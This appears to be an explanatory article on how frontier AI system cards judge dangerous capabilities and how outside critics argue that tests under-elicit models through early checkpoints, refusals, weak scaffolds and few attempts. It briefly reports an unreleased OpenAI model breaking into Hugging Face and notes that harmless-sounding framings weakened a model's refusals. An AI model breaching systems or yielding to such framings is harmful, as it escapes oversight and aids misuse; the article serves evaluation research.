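# Independent critiques of capability elicitation in frontier AI system cards, 2024 to 2026

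## How a system card concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is an AI developer's report on the safety testing of a model, usually published on or near the day the model comes out. The best-known cards cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They describe how a model handles harmful requests, how easily users can trick it, and how it behaves when it works alone. They also report tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or do much of the work of AI research by itself. Developers often conclude that it could not, and then release the model without the safeguards that a dangerous one would need. From 2024 to 2026, researchers, watchdogs and outside testers disputed many of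 these conclusions, mostly because they thought the tests were too weak to support them.

### Why developers test, and what a verdict sets off

Developers choose which capabilities to test based on the harms they fear. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, staff closely track a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible and not already possible with older tools.

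Biology, cybersecurity and AI research meet these criteria. In biology, OpenAI worries first that a model with expert knowledge might guide novices with basic technical training through the laboratory work needed to create a known weapon. In cybersecurity, the concern is that a model could increase the number of attacks by carrying out those that now depend on scarce human skill. The danger in AI research is less direct. A model that does researchers' work could speed up the development of its successors until the company's oversight methods no longer kept up. OpenAI tracks chemical weapons together with biological ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the same three areas, but includes radiological and nuclear weapons in the first and adds harmful manipulation as a fourth.

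Policies of this kind set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit testing organisation METR, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Most of these companies compare test results with the thresholds to decide whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices meaningful uplift in creating known threats, measured against what they could do with the tools of 2021. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. A model reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. High models need strong safeguards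 before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A model that stays below a company's thresholds faces few further requirements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, may "recommend no further action". Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its standard protections if the model was far enough from the thresholds, and otherwise had to put stronger protections in place first. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.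 Anthropic (2026) heavily revised the policy in February 2026 and still described it as voluntary, though GovAI notes that frameworks of this type have become a basis for law in California, New York and the European Union.

A developer that finds its model lacks a dangerous capability avoids the delays, extra security and restricted access that can follow the opposite finding, so outsiders have good reason to want to see its reasoning. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model Astra. It slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was also dealing with a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, an AI company. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting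 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing work. By September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes weeks of delay and a plan to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

### From a model version to a published verdict

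Testers first choose which version of the model to test, because training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, that may differ from the one released to the public. They must also decide how to handle refusals, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses scores the same as one that does not know the answer. One remedy is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained or adjusted not to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from such a version in its tests of Critical biological capability. For the High threshold, OpenAI ran the ordinary model and corrected the scores afterwards.

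The next step is choosing the setup, which includes the instructions, the tools, the time and computing power the model may use, and often a scaffold (software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps). A multiple-choice quiz needs hardly any of this, but a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) needs a lot. In a CTF, a security exercise, the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. For one biology test, on predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, Astra's setup included 5,000 labelled examples, a Python environment and web search.

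The testers then run each task once or several times. They can report the average result or pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. Scoring choices can also change the result. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which raised the score to 90%.

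The threshold for a test often comes from an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had 36 virologists answer its troubleshooting questions. They averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, a score that roughly one in five of them exceeded. OpenAI's card reports results for the four tests behind Astra's High verdict in biology.

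| Test | Threshold | Score as run | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols, open answers | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols, open answers | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

For newer tests tied to the Critical threshold, OpenAI set the cutoffs through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts rather than using a human score. In one case it also used an empirical baseline. OpenAI acknowledged that setting the cutoffs was difficult.

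OpenAI's advisory group uses judgment as well as test scores. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. It may weigh other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Three of Astra's four biology scores were above their marks, and OpenAI treated the model as High, adding that laboratory studies of uplift might change that conclusion. This is a precautionary classification, meaning that the developer treats the model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot show that the model has not.

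Last, the developer publishes the system card. OpenAI promises in its framework to release the scope of testing, the evaluations and its reasoning, with redactions where it considers them necessary to protect safety or intellectual property. The framework defines the thresholds in words but gives no details of the tests, as AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The card is therefore most outsiders' main record of the earlier steps.

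### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a test, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 programming problems. On 15 of those 60, it stops too soon and submits an unfinished answer. On another 10, it finds the right answer but writes it in a format the grading program does not recognise. The testers report 35%, although a person using the model at home would tell it to carry on or read the answer off the screen. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that makes it look less capable than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), an essay that sets out the critics' general case, includes stopping early and misformatting among its complaints.

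Users may also be able to do more with a model after release than evaluators could during testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may allow less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have, and that small differences in prompting can change results considerably. The software around a released model may also improve every month, even if the model itself does not change.

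Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure is. A model that completes a task without cheating or remembering the answer can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model failed in that setup. The score is therefore a lower bound on ability. Developers agree on this. OpenAI calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and Google accepts that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk, except in AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

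To conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, however, a developer needs an upper bound on the model's ability. Suppose *s* is the measured score, *t* is the score at which danger begins, and *m* is the most that better elicitation could add. A card typically reports that *s* is less than *t*, but the developer has to show that *s* + *m* is less than *t*. In the programming example, *s* is 35 and *t* is 50, but *m* is at least 25, so the model's real ability is at least 60, which is above the danger line.

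Correcting for refusals, as OpenAI did with Astra, removes one part of *m*. OpenAI calls the corrected figure a conservative upper bound, which is true with respect to refusals, but the correction doesn't account for a poor scaffold or too little time. Google instead sets "alert thresholds" meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. The stated purpose of this safety buffer is to cover the progress a model may make before the next full assessment. The buffer needs to be wider if it also has to cover weak elicitation.

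### When a failed test rules something out

A rule-out evaluation is a test in which a model's failure is taken as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. The reasoning is that any model able to do the harmful task could also pass the test, so a model that cannot pass the test cannot do the task. This holds only if the test is clearly easier than the real task, the model clearly fails it, and the setup did not cause the failure.

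For a low score to suggest that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the test must be easier than the harmful task and must also require a skill that the task needs. In a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic argued that models without the skills tested by a class of hacking challenges would be unlikely to mount attacks alone or give experts meaningful help. OpenAI made a similar argument about a test on SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model receives laboratory measurements for about half of a set of 411 mutations and must predict the rest. Designing a new protein from scratch is a more open problem, so OpenAI believes that a low score on this test may indicate limited Critical capability. This argument is reasonable for a model working alone but weaker for one that assists an expert, which the Critical threshold also covers, because the expert may have the missing skill or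 specialised software that supplies it.

The case that a model lacks a capability depends partly on how far it scores below the threshold. On the SHP2 test, where 1 is perfect prediction, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.30, so the remaining distance is about twice the last step between models. That margin is moderate, and it depends on a threshold that OpenAI calls preliminary. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. A high score on an easy test does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. It must find a harder test or, as a precaution, classify the model as having the capability. OpenAI dropped its older CTFs from Astra's cyber assessment because models had saturated them.

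A failure caused by the setup is harder to spot from outside, though it can sometimes be detected from the scores. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the model was not told how many to pick. Astra and a helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the older Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right one time in five. If the score is the share of tasks answered correctly, Astra's zero cannot simply reflect what it knows about proteins. More likely, it reflects how the model handled not being told how many to name. OpenAI is retiring the test because of limitations in its design. That is the right decision, because a zero of this kind does not rule out the capability.

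Even a well-supported conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability covers only what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests do not directly measure risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place.

### The critics and their two charges

Several organisations recur in the dispute. AI Lab Watch is Stein-Perlman's site. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies company safety policies and the evidence behind them. Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI and runs benchmarks. METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. SecureBio builds and runs biology tests. The UK AI Security Institute is a government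 body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

Some of these critics are also partner evaluators, outside groups that a developer lets test a model, usually before release. SecureBio examined Astra before launch. METR was one of four groups that began assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Partner evaluators therefore see more than the public does, and they depend on the developer for access.

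In June 2025, Stein-Perlman made two separate criticisms of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The first is that the companies do not explain why their results indicate safety. Many of the scores look strong, yet the reports seldom state what score would have changed the company's conclusion. This is true both in biology, where OpenAI's o3 equalled or beat experts on most of its tests, and in hacking, where pass marks were missing. The reports either omit this score (*t* above) or give it without a reason, a problem that would remain even if the tests were flawless.

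The other charge is that the companies under-elicit their models and disclose too little for outsiders to tell by how much. The unknown here is *m*. In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, Meta reported a result of 5% on a set of cyber tests, and other researchers raised it to 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked and concedes that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. They are good evidence that under-elicitation happens and can be very large, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. They therefore can't establish the essay's broader claim that reported capabilities are substantially weaker than true ones.

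The remedies differ as well. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for a company to write down how it interprets its results and what would change its mind, while better elicitation and outside accountability take more effort. Neither criticism implies that a given verdict was false. Stein-Perlman says, for example, that Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber capabilities but that Meta had not shown it.

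## Which version of the model was tested

Safety staff need a fixed version of a model to test, so developers often give them a checkpoint and keep training. If the released version is more capable than the checkpoint, the scores in the system card understate what the public receives. The margin *m* for what better elicitation could add then also has to cover whatever the model gained after the checkpoint.

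### The o1 checkpoint

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In the system card, OpenAI rated it a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. But on many of the tests, o1 scored no better than o1-preview, the early version already released, and on some it scored worse. When an outside analyst asked what had gone wrong, an OpenAI staff member who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions than the release version.

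Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about AI safety, concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that most of the card described a model OpenAI had not released. Mowshowitz had drafted a review that assumed the scores were o1's, and had found several of them impossible to believe. On 11 December, Mowshowitz sent OpenAI the draft and asked which parts of the card reflected o1 or its stronger variant, o1 pro, and how the company would handle the matter in future. OpenAI had given no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

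Roon's posts were the nearest thing to an official defence. Kahn (2024) reports in *Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe* that Roon wrote that a 100-page safety report takes so long that staff have to prepare it while training continues, and that any "significantly more capable" version does go through the tests. Kahn objected that outsiders cannot check this. OpenAI would also have to know that a new version is significantly more capable before deciding whether to test it, and Roon did not say how the company judges this. Quick general benchmarks might be enough, but they could miss an important change, since a model that merely follows instructions better may do much better on tasks with tools.

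Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final version of o1, because METR's results looked stronger than OpenAI's own. METR replied that it too had tested an earlier checkpoint and that this was stated in the system card, so OpenAI had disclosed part of the problem. The test setup may therefore explain some of the gap that Mowshowitz blamed on the checkpoint.

The mismatch probably did not lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more categories but would have been surprised by a high one, and OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. The criticism is of the procedure, which could fail in the same way with a more capable model.

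OpenAI was more precise a month later. Its *o3-mini System Card* states that red teaming (attempts by testers to draw out harmful behaviour) and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and that all other results came from the final model. OpenAI said it considered the checkpoint results still valid. Readers have to trust that judgment, but they can see which results depend on it.

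The complaint came up again in April 2025. Outsource Accelerator reported that the Financial Times had quoted a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI responded that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Roon's account of o1.

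### How refusals hide ability

Refusals can distort a model's result even if testers have the exact version the public will get. Suppose a model answers 65% of the questions on a test, refuses the rest, and gets 90% of its answers right. It scores 58.5% (0.65 × 0.90) if refusals count as failures, but 90% if the testers drop the refused questions.

Neither number reliably measures ability. If the model answers a share *a* of the questions with accuracy *c*, and would have answered the rest with accuracy *r*, its ability on the whole test is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*, but nobody has observed *r*. Counting refusals as failures sets *r* to zero, which is almost certainly too low. Dropping them sets *r* equal to *c*, which would be reasonable if the model refused at random. But models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder than the others because they are more specialised,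 or easier because a simple question can have an alarming subject.

OpenAI counted refusals as successes for Astra, which sets *r* to one. This upper limit becomes useless as refusals increase, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, OpenAI published two figures on its multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, and the third can be calculated from them.

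| How refusals count | Assumed accuracy on refused questions | Worked example | GPT-5.4, tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 0% | 58.5% | 65% |
| Dropped | Same as on answered questions | 90% | about 80% |
| As successes | 100% | 93.5% | 83.8% |

GPT-5.4 falls well short of the 80% threshold, lands almost exactly on it or passes it, depending only on how OpenAI scores the refusals.

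### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had the same difficulty when it tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it could access from 2 to 9 April 2026. During that week, the filters that normally screen biological content in OpenAI's API were off, but the model's trained refusals remained.

They hardly affected the question-and-answer tests. SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four of these, covering troubleshooting virology experiments, standard methods in molecular biology, laboratory work with selected human pathogens, and, in World Class Bio, knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The last column of the table lists the models that did better on the questions they did not refuse.

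| Test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Refused | Models that scored higher, with share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | none | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | none | Opus 4 (over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 (about 16% each) |

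The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four tests, except one specialist who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio. Many experts answered only part of a test, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. Still, a model that refuses almost nothing and scores this high clearly has the knowledge these tests measure. It was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert on the virology test, and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

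The comparison with older models is much less reliable. Anthropic's Opus 4 did better on the pathogen test, but only on the questions it answered, which were fewer than one in ten. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% when refusals were excluded. If refusals count as failures, those scores fall to about 48% and 47%, below the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's score.

Refusals interfered with the tests that required the model to carry out tasks with software. ABC-Bench has three tasks that combine biology with programming. The checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on each and did better than the median human expert, but it set no record and sometimes made simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. It fully or partly refused one of the tasks in 23% of runs.

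Results were even harder to interpret for ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model uses specialised biological AI tools for protein design. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times with the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, compared with ten times for other models, and met high refusal rates on most tasks. When SecureBio excluded the refusals, the checkpoint performed about as well as other leading models, but so few runs remained that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions.

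In many of the refusals, the model declined and suggested a safer alternative, but its work on that alternative partly or fully solved the original task. On one ABLE task, the model said in every run that it refused, yet it still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score left out all runs with such statements, including those in which the model did what it said it would not do, so dropping refusals can discard direct evidence of ability.

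Three SecureBio experts also ran into refusals when they spent about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints in conversation. The refusals made it hard to find the limits of the models' knowledge in two of the experts' own fields. In some cases, a harmless-sounding framing weakened the refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test how well they would hold up against a determined user, and it concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern. If such a user can persuade the model to answer, refusals prevent testers from measuring an ability that the people they are worried about can still use.

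SecureBio also compared how often the models refused harmful requests, using a separate set of 542 prompts. The checkpoint refused fewer than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4's figure included blocks by OpenAI's filters, which were off for the checkpoint. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how the released model would behave.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the version tested may have mattered too. It lists GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio as 59.7%, 6.5 points above SecureBio's figure for the checkpoint. Counting every refusal as a success would raise SecureBio's figure only to about 58%. Further training could explain the remaining difference, but so could a change in the test or its settings.

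### Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning

A developer can avoid most of the guesswork about refusals by testing a helpful-only version. Retraining a finished model to comply might damage its abilities, so testers should check that its scores on ordinary questions have not dropped.

A developer can go further by fine-tuning the model on biology or hacking problems to find out how good it can become at a dangerous subject. Besides the existing ability that a helpful-only test uncovers, a fine-tuned test shows what someone with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough money could add. Fine-tuning also gives testers an advantage over ordinary users, which partly makes up for users trying far more things after release.

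*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards, and finds that they rarely do. The earlier results show how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the later results show whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes OpenAI's reporting on o1 as the most transparent of the companies compared.

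Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. He praised the commitment but found little public evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had done such tests only on older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, the safety report on o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o that could solve one biological task, but gave no fine-tuned results for newer models.

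OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. That doesn't answer Adler, who had asked whether OpenAI was keeping its own promise. OpenAI changed that promise in the same month, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports Adler's objection that the new text no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote, while welcoming the update overall.

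One reader of Adler's essay pointed out that even testing a fine-tuned model cannot show the most it could do, because scaffolds keep improving after release. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test those either.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran a thorough test of this kind four months later, for the August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can train away such a model's refusals, so OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

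They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web, answer questions from several biology datasets, and find mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

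Refusals can make a model appear much less capable than it is. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The gains were smaller on the other biology tests, and the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

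The cyber results barely changed. The model had never refused those tasks, so removing refusals revealed no extra capability. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time or giving up too soon. Its score on professional-level CTFs rose slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, gpt-oss beat a helpful-only o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests the two were about equal. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss was no better than o3 on any test. The researchers also concluded that gpt-oss was only a small advance on other downloadable models. They had not fine-tuned those models, which probably exaggerated the advance and so biased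 the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion.

The comparison with o3 is weaker support because it depends on the verdict on o3 being right. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before release, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in published protocols, so the verdict depended heavily on that one result. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data.

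METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR had marked six as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. Following one of these, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance and reran every model. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI said that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds with METR. The study gave outsiders a much better idea of how far elicitation could raise the scores, but they still did not know what score would have led OpenAI to classify the model as High.

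For METR's review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and stated that its conclusions had not changed.

The gpt-oss study shows that OpenAI can run the tests Adler asked for, but the model tested was mostly weaker than o3. For its strongest models in 2026, including Astra, OpenAI reports some helpful-only tests. For GPT-5.6, SecureBio received two ordinary checkpoints and a version OpenAI calls "railfree", which dealt with the obstacle SecureBio had met in April. On the main knowledge tests, OpenAI published only the best score from any version, so readers can't tell how much refusals had lowered the scores. OpenAI's summary of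 its elicitation methods for GPT-5.6 mentions scaffolding and prompting, and lists fine-tuning among the methods that could elicit more ability than its tests found.

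## How tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts change a score

Once testers have the right version of a model and have dealt with its refusals, they still have to choose a prompt, tools, a scaffold, a budget of time or text, and a number of attempts for each task. Poor choices can hide most of a model's ability. In one set of hacking tests from 2024, the same model scored 0.02 in one setup and 1.00 in another.

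### The parts of a setup

The prompt sets the task and the form of the answer, and it can determine whether the model reasons in writing. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so it often does better when it can write down intermediate steps, much as a person does long division better on paper. A prompt that demands only the final answer prevents this. Newer models such as o1 reason at length by default, but testers can often switch that reasoning off or limit its length.

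Tools make up for what a model does badly in text. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic, a debugger shows what a program is doing while it runs, and a search engine finds facts that the model never learned. Tools also give the model feedback. A model that can run its own code sees the error message and can try again, instead of having to get everything right the first time.

The scaffold controls what happens between the model's steps. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes one called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rates each of the six twice on a scale from −2 to 2. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating. METR had started with a simpler scaffold that worked well for most leading models, but DeepSeek-V3 did much better with Triframe. For research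 engineering tasks, METR switched to another scaffold, AIDE, because it beat Triframe in early runs. A tester who uses one scaffold for every model and every task will probably under-elicit some of them.

A run's budget limits the steps, time or tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) it can use. A small budget cuts off runs that would have succeeded. A larger one does little to help a model that is stuck. For example, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes repeated the same failed action a very large number of times.

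Extra attempts raise a score only if the testers count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, or keep the best result. If they report the average of all runs, more runs make the score more precise but don't tend to raise it.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests for language models that Meta published in April 2024. For some tests, a generator wrote small programs with a security flaw and random details, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to find an input too long for the memory set aside for it, so that the excess would overwrite a neighbouring value. It earned half the points for changing that value and full points if the new value was a number in the required range. Most models scored zero, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged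 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, pointed out that the setup was restrictive. The model received the program's source code and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning. It could not run the program to test its answer. Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, tools a human researcher would expect to have. It also checked automatically whether each solution worked. The model could make up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

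Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times, which lets readers separate the effect of more attempts from that of a better setup. These are their results on the buffer overflow tests.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
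| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised its score to only 0.20, and all of those solutions earned half points, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with more attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, probably because it could not reliably chain several tool calls. Neither prompt mentioned that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

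The jump from 5% to 100% is the largest in the study. On a second group of tests, in which the model had to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76. But a better crash detector alone had doubled its single-attempt score to 0.32, and some of the generated programs contained an unintended shortcut. With the shortcut removed and 20 attempts with each setup, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, which is still a large improvement but far smaller than the twentyfold gain on the first group.

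None of this made the models dangerous, and Glazunov and Brand thought substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter to security researchers' daily work. Each test program contains a flaw that the model always reaches in the same way, while a researcher facing a large system must first work out where to look. Meta's conclusion may well have been right about the models of early 2024, but Meta was mistaken to draw it from these scores, because the test format could hide large differences in ability. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro did far worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but with tools it did nearly five times as well.

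The tests were also weak evidence of danger. Bhatt and colleagues wrote that a model able to solve them reliably would be a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo then solved all the buffer overflow tests, but Project Zero saw no such breakthrough.

Glazunov and Brand did not test any Llama models, so their results do not show that Meta had underestimated its own models. Llama might have gained as much from Naptime as GPT-4 Turbo did, or as little as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

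Meta could have measured the effect of tools and scaffolds on its new Llama 3 models in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) cited Naptime's results but kept the bare prompt for its exploitation tests and left tools and scaffolds to future work. On those tests, Llama 3 405B, the largest of the models, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which the paper called incremental progress. In another test, the model tried to attack a Windows server from a Linux machine, where it could run commands and respond to the results. None of its exploits worked in 85 runs. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried prompts that make a model reason or plan, and that a skilled attacker with a better scaffold or a fine-tuned model might do better. They still judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low, without estimating how much better such an attacker might do.

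They also argued that Llama 3 posed about the same risk as other available models. This argument needs only a fair comparison rather than an upper bound, which seems safer, but a poor setup can also rank models wrongly, as it did with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The same problem appeared later with OpenAI's GPT-5. XBOW, a security company, reported that the model was much better at hacking inside XBOW's own agent than OpenAI's tests had suggested.

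### The RE-Bench discrepancy

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, is a less clear-cut case. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes describes one task in which the model must build a language model without division or exponentiation, so that it can't just repeat a standard solution. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's.

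When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported an average score of 0.24 on four of these tasks and described this as well below human performance. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests. But METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from that previous model on the same four tasks, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result and ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

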